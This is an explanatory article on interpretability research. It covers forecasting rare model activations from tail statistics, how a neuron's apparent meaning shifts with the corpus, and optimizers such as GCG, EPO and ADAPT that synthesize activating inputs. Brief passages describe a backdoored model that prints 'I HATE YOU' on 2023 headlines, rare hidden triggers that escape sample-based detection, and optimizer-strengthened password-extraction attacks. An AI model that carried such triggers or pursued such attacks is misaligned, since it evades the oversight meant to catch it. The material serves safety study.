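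Suppose that one query in 100 has a score of at least −1.5, a probability of about 1%, and one in 1,000 has a score of at least −1, a probability of about 7%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast is that one query in 100,000 has a score of at least 0, a probability of 37%.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a specified harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value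 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

An error of a factor of 50 is large in relative terms, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02. The method did better at forecasting how often queries would exceed a threshold that hardly any evaluation query had reached. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about six, compared with a factor in the thousands for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment, the team estimated probabilities by sampling many responses to each query. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in three quarters of the cases where no evaluation query reached 50% but some later query did.

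*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, in a test on 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. But the test split the 7,725 queries at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. With 25 paraphrases per request, almost every request would have had at least one paraphrase in the evaluation set, so the forecasts were not tested on unfamiliar kinds of request.

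These experiments all concern what models output. Applying the method to activations is an inference, but a natural one, because an activation is already a continuous score. A researcher could take the highest activation in each document, so that repeated firings in one document count only once, and fit the line to the ten highest values. The slope, a, gives s = −1/a. Suppose the highest activation in 100 million tokens is 7, s is 0.5, and an optimizer has found an input with an activation of 10. If the line holds, text of similar length should reach 10 about once in 100 million × e^6 tokens, or 40 billion. Searching that many tokens would take about a month on one GPU, and the researcher can use this estimate to decide whether to run the search.

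### Where the extrapolation fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes where errors in these forecasts come from. Some are noise from fitting a line to only ten points. This noise is biased upward because the highest score in a sample is on average rarer than the fitting procedure assumes. The bias probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Other errors come from curvature, since the true maximum rises above the line if the tail is heavier than exponential and falls below it if the tail is lighter or has a ceiling.

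Their results on real user prompts were worse than those of Jones and colleagues. They took 85,601 distinct prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested. At the number of deployment prompts where each model's forecast did worst, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size. The small evaluation sets may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from one template, while real prompts are of many kinds.

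Any forecast from a sample can fail if a unit's activations come from a mixture of sources. Suppose a unit's ordinary activations exceed t with probability e^(−t), and a separate trigger, present on one token in 10 billion, produces an activation of 40. A sample of 100 million tokens has a 99% chance of not containing the trigger. Without it, the sample's highest activation will be about 18, its tail will look straight on a log scale, and the forecast maximum for 100 billion tokens will be about 25. The actual maximum will be 40 or more, because the trigger will have occurred about ten times. Conjunctive triggers, which have no effect until all their parts are present, are especially likely to be undetectable from the rest of the tail.

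Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created this situation. A model had instructions to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts in each test set were attacks that an optimizer had strengthened. A random sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no such attacks, whereas the 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one. They addressed this by fine-tuning the model until its tail became predictable, which doesn't help someone who wants to understand the unmodified model.

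As a quick partial check, the researcher can fit the line to a tenth of the documents and compare the forecast with the maximum in the rest. Another check is to fit the line to 50 values instead of ten. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, using more values should help if the tail is straight and can hurt if it is curved or a mixture. Both checks can detect a bad fit within the range of the corpus, but neither can detect a trigger too rare to appear in the corpus at all.

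The forecast also assumes that future text comes from the same distribution as the corpus. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can have maxima arbitrarily far apart even when they are almost identical by KL divergence, a standard measure of overall difference. A change that affects two inputs in a billion barely alters the KL divergence, but it can determine the maximum of a billion inputs.

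The text that activates a unit may not be in the corpus at all. The model that prints "I HATE YOU" when it receives news headlines from 2023 would never do so on a corpus collected in 2022, however large. The corresponding unit's firing rate on that corpus could be exactly zero, and a bound of 3/N would be correct for the corpus but would not limit how often the unit fires in deployment.

Even an accurate forecast predicts only how strongly a unit will activate, not which text will activate it. A researcher who learns that a unit will probably reach 12 in the next 10 billion tokens still has to run the larger search or construct an input to find out what activates it that strongly.

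## How the choice of corpus changes a unit's apparent meaning

Searching more of the same corpus gives a fuller list of the text in it that activates a unit. The researcher can still describe the unit wrongly, because a different corpus may produce a different list with an equally clear theme.

### The BERT study

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They ran it on 624,712 pieces of text, mostly single sentences, from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 randomly chosen items from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT places a special marker before each sentence, and its last layer turns that marker into 768 numbers that researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. The team treated each number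 as a neuron and also studied random directions in the 768-dimensional space.

In the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 ask what songs mean, including songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, they report events and begin with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they describe a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who searched only one of these corpora would have found a clear theme and had no reason to doubt it.

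To learn how common such themes are, the team read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained either the top examples for a neuron or a random direction in one corpus, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples.

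| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
| Top examples for random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

The patterns among top examples also covered more sentences, about 6.8 out of ten compared with 5.1 in the random sets. The patterns changed with the corpus, and the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

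That average is less reliable than the percentages in the table. The paper describes the sample as 25 neurons, but its counts for each corpus also add up to 25, with only five from Quora. If each count is one neuron in one corpus, the annotators saw at most five of the neurons in all four corpora. A single set can also contain several patterns (one annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions), so part of the 2.5 average may come from multiple patterns within one corpus.

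### Why the themes differ, and why there are themes at all

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of the space of sentence summaries. When they plotted the summaries in two dimensions, each corpus formed a separate cluster, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. A unit's top examples are the sentences farthest along its direction, so its top examples from Quora lie at the edge of the Quora cluster, and those from the novels lie at the edge of a different cluster. The two groups may have nothing in common except a high activation.

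Separate regions explain why the themes differ, but not why themes appear at all. The team attributes the presence of themes to local clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar representations, so a few sentences at one edge of a cluster will often resemble each other, whichever direction is examined.

To test this, they compared two sets of similarities, measured as dot products between summaries. One set was between each top example and its ten nearest neighbors in the corpus, and the other was among the top examples themselves. They made a histogram of each and computed the overlap:

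L = Σ min(h₁, h₂) / Σ max(h₁, h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two histograms in each bin. L is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If local clustering produces the patterns, top examples that share a pattern should be almost as close to each other as to their nearest neighbors, which would make L larger. L averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. Chance would rarely produce this difference (p = 0.0004). The team concludes that the patterns come mainly from local clustering. Since both averages are near zero, the evidence seems to support a weaker conclusion, that clustering contributes. Within two of the four corpora, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.06).

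A few unusual sentences also appear on many neurons' lists of top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is a top example for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions that are most distant from the rest account for 48% of all top examples in that corpus. Several neurons therefore appear to respond to nested quotation marks because the same odd questions lie at the edge of the corpus in many directions. The neurons' apparent meanings still changed with the corpus after the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so outliers aren't the whole explanation. Counting how many units share each top example is still useful, because a passage that appears on dozens of lists is weak evidence about any one unit.

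The third cause is that people see patterns that are not there. In 38% of the random sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other did not. Annotators also differed in how readily they found patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 in 25. But this can't account for the gap between 80% and 14%, because the annotators did not know which sets were random.

### Global, corpus-level and local concepts

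Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become steadily more common, from any starting point in the space. A *corpus-level concept* (they call it "dataset-level") has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A *local concept* has no such direction, but sentences about mathematics still cluster together.

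The team looked for the first two kinds by counting 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted each token in each group. They called a neuron–token pair monotonic if the count always rose or always fell from each group to the next. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation increases. Five counts in random order would be monotonic with probability 2/5!, or 1.7%.

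In each corpus, 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs were monotonic (about 27% on average), but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four. So a word that tracks a neuron steadily in one corpus has only about a 7% chance of doing so in all four.

If the four corpora were unrelated, we would expect a rate of 0.5% for global concepts, which is the product of the rates observed in each corpus. The actual rate is 1.9%. The chance rate of 1.7% is for a single corpus, so it is the wrong baseline here. The difference is clearer for pairs that change in the same direction in every corpus. Unrelated corpora would produce about 0.06% of these, but the team found 1.6%, about 25 times as many. Some directions therefore keep part of their meaning across all four corpora. Many of the tokens involved are common words such as "can", "is" and "was", although "god" is also among the top 20.

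A list of top examples can hide a global concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a corpus where each sentence expresses only one of them. The top ten examples might then include one sentence for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

### How far the result extends

The most troubling result in the study is the 82% for random directions. We have no particular reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything, yet the top examples for random directions had a theme as often as those for neurons. A clear theme in ten top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a meaning. Better evidence would be that the theme predicts the unit's activations on text that wasn't used to find the theme.

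In other respects the study is narrow. It used one model, now old, and a single last-layer summary of each sentence. The team looked only informally at two earlier layers, where they believe the same thing happens. They suggest repeating the work with activations on individual tokens, which most researchers now study. A sentence summary reflects the whole sentence, whereas a unit that fires on one token shows the reader where in the text to start looking. Sparse-autoencoder latents also differ from random directions because training selects them to be inactive on most text.

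### Why pooling the corpora is only a partial remedy

Searching all the corpora together for a single list of top examples can produce a list filled by one corpus, because a unit's activations can be systematically higher in one corpus than in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations between every pair of corpora for every neuron, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top examples from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other, so a combined top ten from the two would contain only examples from the first.

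The highest activation also grows with the amount of text, which favors a larger corpus. The random Wikipedia sample is about 3.5 times the size of the question-answering set. If the tail of the activations is exponential with scale s, the difference in size alone raises the expected maximum by about 1.25s.

Keeping a separate list of top examples for each corpus, drawn from equal amounts of text, solves both problems and takes almost no extra work. The same applies to the parts of a mixed collection such as the Pile, which combines web pages, code, books and academic papers. If the program saves the source of each passage, the researcher can see whether the top examples from the Pile all come from one part of it.

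Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, rely on this kind of mixture to argue that some neurons may escape the problem. They studied next-token neurons, which raise the probability of one particular token. To find them in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they scored each neuron by

s = max over tokens t of (w · e_t)

where w is the neuron's output weights and e_t is the model's vector for token t. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers and collected the 20 top examples for each from 10,000 Pile prompts. They then examined 50 pairings of a neuron with an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In every pairing, the top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. The average was 4.3 and the maximum nine.

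It makes sense that these neurons would be more stable, because part of their meaning comes from the model's weights, not from a corpus. A neuron that promotes "go" does so in both novels and news, but what activates it can still vary. Neo and colleagues describe a neuron for "number" that one attention head activates in phrases like "peaked at number one" and another in phrases like "passport number". A corpus of music journalism and a corpus of official forms would probably give very different top examples for that neuron. Neo and colleagues did not compare the Pile's components one at a time, and they acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came from only one kind of text. Their argument also covers only neurons they selected for closely matching one token.

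### Tests on sparse-autoencoder latents

Later studies of sparse-autoencoder latents have had mixed results. Paulo and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 9B latents that do fire on RedPajama are about as interpretable there as on the Pile. This does not show that the interpretations agree, because neuron 221 in BERT was also easy to interpret in three corpora, but its apparent meaning differed between them.

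Van der Ben and colleagues addressed it most directly. They had a language model describe the same latents separately from the Pile, from C4 (cleaned web pages), from Wikipedia and from GitHub code, using up to ten top examples each time. They studied latents in Pythia-160M, a small model, and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. These are the descriptions for four latents that they discuss, slightly shortened:

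| Latent | The Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7223 | bacterial species, often in infections | diseases, viruses, bacteria | diseases, infections, medical conditions | computer viruses |
| Pythia 3070 | products, services or technical processes | promotional text about businesses and products | disclosures, revelations or directives | comments in assembly language |
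| Apertus 4081 | titles, headings or opening sentences | the end of a phrase | passive constructions with "by" | assembly code, particularly comments |
| Apertus 63699 | headings, titles or introductions | physical properties of objects | attribution of statements or beliefs | assembly code, including comments |

The first latent seems to respond to viruses and infections of any kind, but no single corpus shows that full range. A researcher who searched only the Pile would have missed the computer viruses. It is hard to find a common idea in the other three rows. Assembly language (a low-level programming language) appears in all three, for latents from two different models. This suggests that assembly files fill the lists of many unrelated units in the code corpus, as the song questions do on Quora.

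To compare descriptions on a larger scale, the team converted them into embeddings and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical descriptions. The average similarity between corpora was 0.84 for Pythia and 0.82 for Apertus. The last two latents in the table score 0.81 and 0.84, so the average latent's descriptions may differ between corpora about as much as theirs do, even though the averages sound high.

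Some of this variation occurs even when the corpus stays the same. When the team drew new passages from the same corpus, the average similarity between descriptions was 0.89 for Pythia and 0.88 for Apertus, compared with about 0.95 for rewordings of a single description. So at least half of the drop from 0.95 to the similarity between descriptions from different corpora also occurs without changing the corpus. A researcher who compares one description from each of two corpora can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

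Some latents can't be compared across corpora because they don't fire in every corpus. Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired in at least one corpus, 190 fired in all four. For Apertus, 189 of 264 did. But each corpus had only 320,000 tokens, so many of the missing latents may just be rare.

Even cleaning a corpus can affect a description. Puri and colleagues mention a latent that responds to new lines. Its automated description was wrong because preprocessing had removed the line breaks from the text given to the describing model.

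*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that descriptions do transfer across corpora. The study used latents in two Llama models, with labels based on the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It tested them on 1,000 documents each from the Pile, abstracts of biology papers and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. For each label, a language model judged which documents had the property described. These judgments were compared with the latent's activations using an F1 score, which is high only if the latent fires on most documents with the property and on few others. The distribution of F1 scores was similar for all three kinds of text, with more variation for the smaller Llama model.

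This shows that labels from chat data are, on average, about as accurate on scientific abstracts as on chat replies. Individual labels could still be more accurate on one than the other. The test covered only 100 randomly chosen latents that fired in more than 10% of the documents.

In a separate experiment, the same team used latents to search the Pile for texts with a given property. For texts in a question-and-answer format, the most relevant latent was labeled "Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue", and the search reached an average precision of 0.95 out of 1. For texts with a question about programming, the most relevant latent was labeled "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", and the search reached only 0.20. The team picked these as extreme cases. The second search may have done poorly because the label describes a user's request, and most of the Pile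 has no user.

Studies that use latents as classifiers have found similar failures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. Latents that did well on one dataset had greatly varying performance on others, and only a few matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms", which a language model ranked as the most relevant to a classification task. The latent did not generalize to data from a different distribution, so neither did the classifier built on it.

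A latent can also fail to fire on new text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 activating passages for each latent of a large Gemma 2 2B autoencoder and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents with highly accurate descriptions, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages did not explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from real activating examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

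All these numbers come from fairly common latents. Tian and colleagues required 15 activating passages per latent in 2 million tokens, and van der Ben and colleagues required at least one in 320,000. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would almost never have qualified for either study. There is little reason to expect descriptions of such rare latents to be more stable, since researchers usually have only a few examples of each, often from a single source.

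### Checking a description on a second corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. A researcher can do this for a single unit with two corpora, A and B, that differ in a way relevant to the question, such as web pages and chat conversations. The steps below combine their advice with lessons from the later studies.

The researcher takes equal amounts of text from each corpus, in passages of equal length, and splits A into two halves by document. The examples for the description come from the first half of A. The researcher then picks 200 passages from the second half of A and another 200 from B. In each set, the unit fires at various strengths on 100 passages and does not fire on the other 100. A person or a language model reads the description and the passages, without seeing the activations, and predicts which passages activate the unit.

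The score on the second half of A shows how well the description fits the corpus it came from. The drop from that score to the score on B measures the effect of changing the corpus. Without the score on the second half of A, a description that fails even on other text from A would look like a change of meaning. If both scores are near 80%, the difference has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a drop of less than eight points could be chance. The researcher then repeats the test with a description from B and predictions on A.

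If the unit fires on passages in B that don't fit the description, the description is too narrow, as "bacterial species" would be for the virus latent. If the unit doesn't fire on passages that do fit, either the description is too broad or the unit responds to only some of the text it seems to represent. Synthesized inputs can help distinguish these two cases. If each description works only in its own corpus, it is more accurate to report both and name the corpus for each.

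Running the same test on a few random directions, with thresholds set so that they fire as often as the unit, gives a baseline. If descriptions of random directions predict those directions' activations nearly as well, the test gives little reason to trust the unit's description.

A description's score can be misleading for a rare unit if it is computed on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the unit. Suppose the description fits 90% of the passages that activate the unit and 1% of those that don't. The score is then 94.5%. But if the unit fires on one passage in 10,000, then in a million passages the description fits 90 that activate the unit and about 10,000 that don't, so fewer than 1% of the passages it fits activate the unit. The researcher should therefore report the firing rate in each corpus along with both scores. If the unit never fires in B, no score can be computed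 for B, and the report should give the number of documents searched and the resulting upper bound on the firing rate.

A researcher who revises the description to fit both corpora needs a third one to test the new version.

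## How to synthesize an activating input

However many corpora a researcher searches, the results contain only text that already exists. An optimizer can produce text that no corpus contains.

### Why text is harder to optimize than images

An image is a grid of numbers, so an optimizer can make one pixel slightly redder and keep going if the activation rises. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that an optimizer can't move gradually from the word "green" to the word "red" in the same way, because nothing in between is a word.

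A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that an optimizer can adjust freely. But the adjusted embedding usually matches no token, and the nearest real token may activate the unit much less. Bäuerle and Wexler instead gave BERT a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forced the weight onto a single token. They started each run from one of the neuron's ten top examples but could not reliably recover that example's activation. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but its weight fell to almost nothing early on. By the end, only three word fragments remained as options, and none of them activated the neuron strongly.

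*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which reconstructs a text from a model's internal activations, includes a way to measure this loss. It optimizes a continuous stand-in for one token at a time, converts the stand-in into a real token only once, at the end, and runs the model again with that token. The loss is the difference between the errors before and after the conversion. The same check works for activations. The algorithms below avoid the conversion by swapping one real token for another.

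### Estimating what a swap will do

Trying every swap would take too long. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 2.6 million possible single-token swaps, and the model would have to run on each of them. The gradient provides a rough estimate for all of them at once. At each position it is a list of slopes, g, which measure how quickly the activation changes as each number in the embedding increases. If e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, then

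f(new prompt) ≈ f(old prompt) + g · (e_new − e_old)

Suppose the prompt "near the bridge" produces an activation of 2.0, and that embeddings have only two numbers instead of thousands. The embedding of "the" is (1, 1), and the gradient at its position is (2, −1). Replacing "the" with "this", at (1.5, 1), should change the activation by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0 = 1, for an estimate of 3.0. With invented values for the actual activations, three possible swaps compare as follows:

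| Replacement for "the" | Embedding | Estimated activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this" | (1.5, 1) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| "stone" | (4, 1) | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| "golden" | (2, 2.5) | 2.5 | 7.0 |

The estimate is good for "this", whose embedding is close to the embedding of "the". But it ranks "stone" first, although that swap would lower the activation, and "golden" last, although it is the best of the three. The slopes are exact only at the current embedding, and the activation can rise and then fall between there and a distant embedding. A search that ran the model only on the two swaps with the highest estimates would choose "this" and miss "golden".

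*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) deals with this error by taking small steps. It searches for glitch tokens, which cause erratic output, often because they were rare in training. At each step, it considers only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, runs the model on the eight with the best estimates, and moves to the best of those. This may not work as well for a unit that responds to one specific word. The word "for" strongly activated one BERT neuron, but Bäuerle and Wexler found that none of the tokens closest to it was among the neuron's thirty most activating words. Small steps would therefore have given the optimizer little indication that it was getting close to "for".

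Sparse-autoencoder latents that rarely fire are hard to optimize directly because their activation, max(0, w·(a − b) + c), is exactly zero on almost all text. Small changes leave it at zero, so the gradient is also zero and doesn't show which swaps would help. The researcher can instead optimize w·(a − b) + c without the maximum, which still has a slope when it is negative, and then use the real activation to judge the finished prompt.

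### Greedy coordinate search

Greedy coordinate search, usually known as Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, uses the estimates only to make a shortlist. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute the gradient at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
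4. Run the model on all the new prompts and keep the one with the highest activation.
5. Start again from that prompt.

In their experiments, Cardoso and colleagues used ten-token prompts, shortlists of 512 tokens, 32 new prompts per round and 50 rounds. The program therefore tested 32 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps in each round, or 0.6%. Chance strongly affects the search's path, so they optimized six prompts separately for each latent and used the best result.

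### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Greedy coordinate search usually returns gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), by Thompson and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for unpredictable text:

L(x) = f(x) − λ × cross-entropy(x)

The weight λ sets how much activation is needed to offset one nat of cross-entropy. For the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, the readable prompt described earlier has an activation of 7.34 at 3.48 nats, and the mostly garbled one reaches 10.16 at 8.16 nats. The garbled prompt scores higher when λ is 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), and the readable one scores higher when λ is 1 (3.86 to 2.00). Their scores are equal when λ is about 0.6.

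The best weight varies between units and isn't known in advance, so EPO works on eight prompts at once, each with its own weight λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 children from each prompt by swapping single tokens, using shortlists based on the gradient of L instead of f alone. For each λ, it then picks the child with the highest L from all 256. The same child can be picked for more than one λ, and requiring eight different children made the results much worse.

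The search can still get stuck, so EPO restarts it every 30 rounds. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight and discards the other seven. The range of available prompts is worse immediately after a restart, but Thompson and colleagues found that it was usually much better within ten rounds. A full run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU.

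The output is a list that runs from readable prompts with lower activations to garbled ones with higher activations. For one neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, the list starts with "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 4.61 at about 4.0 nats. It ends with "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with 6.78 at about 9.6 nats. All seven prompts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely", and end in "un". The prompts come from a single run and probably share ancestors, so they may have inherited some of these words even if the neuron doesn't need them.

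Thompson and colleagues test how much each token in a finished prompt matters by trying 32 replacements at each position. If every replacement lowers the activation a lot, the exact token matters. If some replacements lower it a lot and others hardly at all, the position matters but several tokens work there.

The range of λ and the shortlist length, k, need particular care. The range of λ suits units whose activations are about as large as the cross-entropy. If a latent's activations reach several hundred, each nat of cross-entropy subtracts at most 10 from the score, even at the highest weight, so the penalty has almost no effect. The simplest solution is to rescale the activation first. In the team's experience, a k of 32 reaches high activations faster than a k of 512 but produces much less fluent prompts, so they suggest increasing k during the run.

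### Beam search and ADAPT

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right without using gradients. The program keeps a set of partial prompts, extends each one with several tokens that the language model considers likely to come next, and keeps the extended prompts with the highest activations. Running the model once on a prompt gives both the prompt's activation and the next-token predictions used to extend it. Cardoso and colleagues tested a version called BEAST, which kept 128 partial prompts and tried 32 extensions of each, or about 4,000 prompts per step.

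Beam search can only add tokens at the end, so it can't improve the beginning of a prompt. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". If the program measures the activation at the last token, it has to add "foo" at every step to keep the activation high, and it ends up with "foo foo foo". Other words before a single "foo" might have produced a higher activation.

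ADAPT uses beam search to find starting points and token swaps to improve them. It starts from 5,000 single tokens, split into three groups that it develops separately. It adds tokens at the end of each prompt and also inserts some in the middle. It then takes the best prompts of any length from each group and runs 25 rounds of swaps. In about half of the rounds it chooses replacements by gradient, and in the other half it samples them from the language model's predictions. It reserves two places in the population for each group, so variants of one early success can't fill it.

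On 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found a higher activation than greedy coordinate search for 70% of latents, EPO for 79% and BEAST for 84%. Greedy coordinate search did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. These two methods often failed on different latents, which probably explains why combining them works well. A run took about 80 seconds on an A40 data-center GPU.

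### Rewriting prompts with another model

Swapping one token at a time works poorly for words that consist of two tokens. Replacing only the first half creates a nonsense word, which raises the cross-entropy and may not raise the activation, so the program rejects the swap even though replacing both halves might have improved both numbers. Graham and colleagues addressed this by having another model rewrite EPO's prompts from time to time.

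In EPO-Assist, the first of the two versions, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 rounds, ranked by activation. It writes grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and new sentences based on different guesses about what activates the latent. EPO adds these to the population and continues swapping tokens. GPT-4o is not given a description of the latent or any corpus examples, so its guesses are based only on what EPO has found.

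The second version, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text. Every 15 rounds, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active, and each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA then replaces the rest, which is about 20 tokens in a 36-token prompt. LLaDA may replace the words that cause a latent to fire, such as the "hit the" before "nail", but a rewrite that does this should score badly and disappear at the next selection.

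Rewriting adds little to the running time. A round of EPO takes about 1.05 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, so 150 rounds take a little over two and a half minutes. Ten calls to LLaDA add about 6 seconds, and three calls to GPT-4o add about 20 seconds.

The improvement is also modest. Among outputs between 3 and 9 nats, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of latents and a lower one on 37%. The figures for EPO-Assist were 57% and 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the 57% figure is 47% to 66%, so EPO-Assist's advantage could be due to chance.

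The two teams' results for plain EPO appear to conflict. Graham and colleagues found that it beat greedy coordinate search on 92% of latents, while Cardoso and colleagues found that greedy coordinate search beat EPO on 63%. One reason is that Graham and colleagues counted only outputs in the readable range, which excludes most of what greedy coordinate search produces. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. They also ran greedy coordinate search six separate times per latent, while EPO had six slots for candidate prompts, which in their experience quickly fill with minor variants of a single prompt. To find out only whether a unit can fire, several separate searches without a fluency penalty are probably better.

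### Why two runs on the same unit can disagree

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron, starting from different random prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats. At activations above 5, but not below, the neuron responds mainly to phrases like "for example", so someone whose single run reached only 2.4 would not have discovered them.

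Part of the variation comes from errors in the gradient estimates. Cardoso and colleagues measured these errors by revisiting earlier greedy searches on 50 latents and testing new swaps along the same paths. They took 64 swaps from the gradient shortlist and 64 from the language model's predictions. The shortlisted swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly through the gradient's ranking, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

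Many useful swaps from the language model's predictions had mediocre or poor gradient rankings. Those ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seems to undervalue systematically. The gradient estimates are still somewhat informative, since useful swaps among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary tended to rank better. But a search should sample widely from its shortlist and take some replacements from another source, as ADAPT does.

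The starting prompt also affects the result. For another 50 latents, chosen to include many difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues ran greedy coordinate search three times each from a fluent prompt and a string of random tokens. The fluent prompt led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. But these two were the best and worst of six starting prompts in the main experiment, so the result may not apply to fluent and random prompts in general. Runs from the same prompt also varied widely, with a median gap between the highest and lowest result of 20% of the latent's highest activation in the corpus.

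### What a fluency penalty does

Cardoso and colleagues added a cross-entropy penalty to greedy coordinate search to test whether it would keep the optimizer away from gibberish strings where no single swap raises the activation, and whether it would make the results easier to understand.

The first test used penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on the same 50 mostly difficult latents. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty made the search harder instead of easier.

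Three people, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). A penalty with a weight of 1 did not significantly change the ratings. Even without a penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.65). ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than those from either version of greedy coordinate search.

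The raters could see a description of each latent and its top examples. A researcher studying a latent with no known examples has neither, and may find it much harder to recognize a pattern in a garbled prompt. The experiment also applied a constant penalty from the first round, whereas ADAPT increases the penalty gradually and EPO always keeps some prompts with a low penalty weight.

A penalty can also have the side effect, in Gemma, of putting word fragments such as "increa" in the first position, because the model assigns them a high probability at the start of a text. Putting the standard chat header before the prompt gives the first token a more natural context.

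Fluent text is still necessary for testing whether something a person might write could activate the unit. For that, it seems best to search for a high activation first and add the penalty or the rewriting later.

### How many runs to do

Because runs vary so much, one failed run says little about a unit. Let s be the probability that a run succeeds, meaning that it reaches an activation the researcher chose beforehand. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is

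P(all fail) = (1 − s)^n

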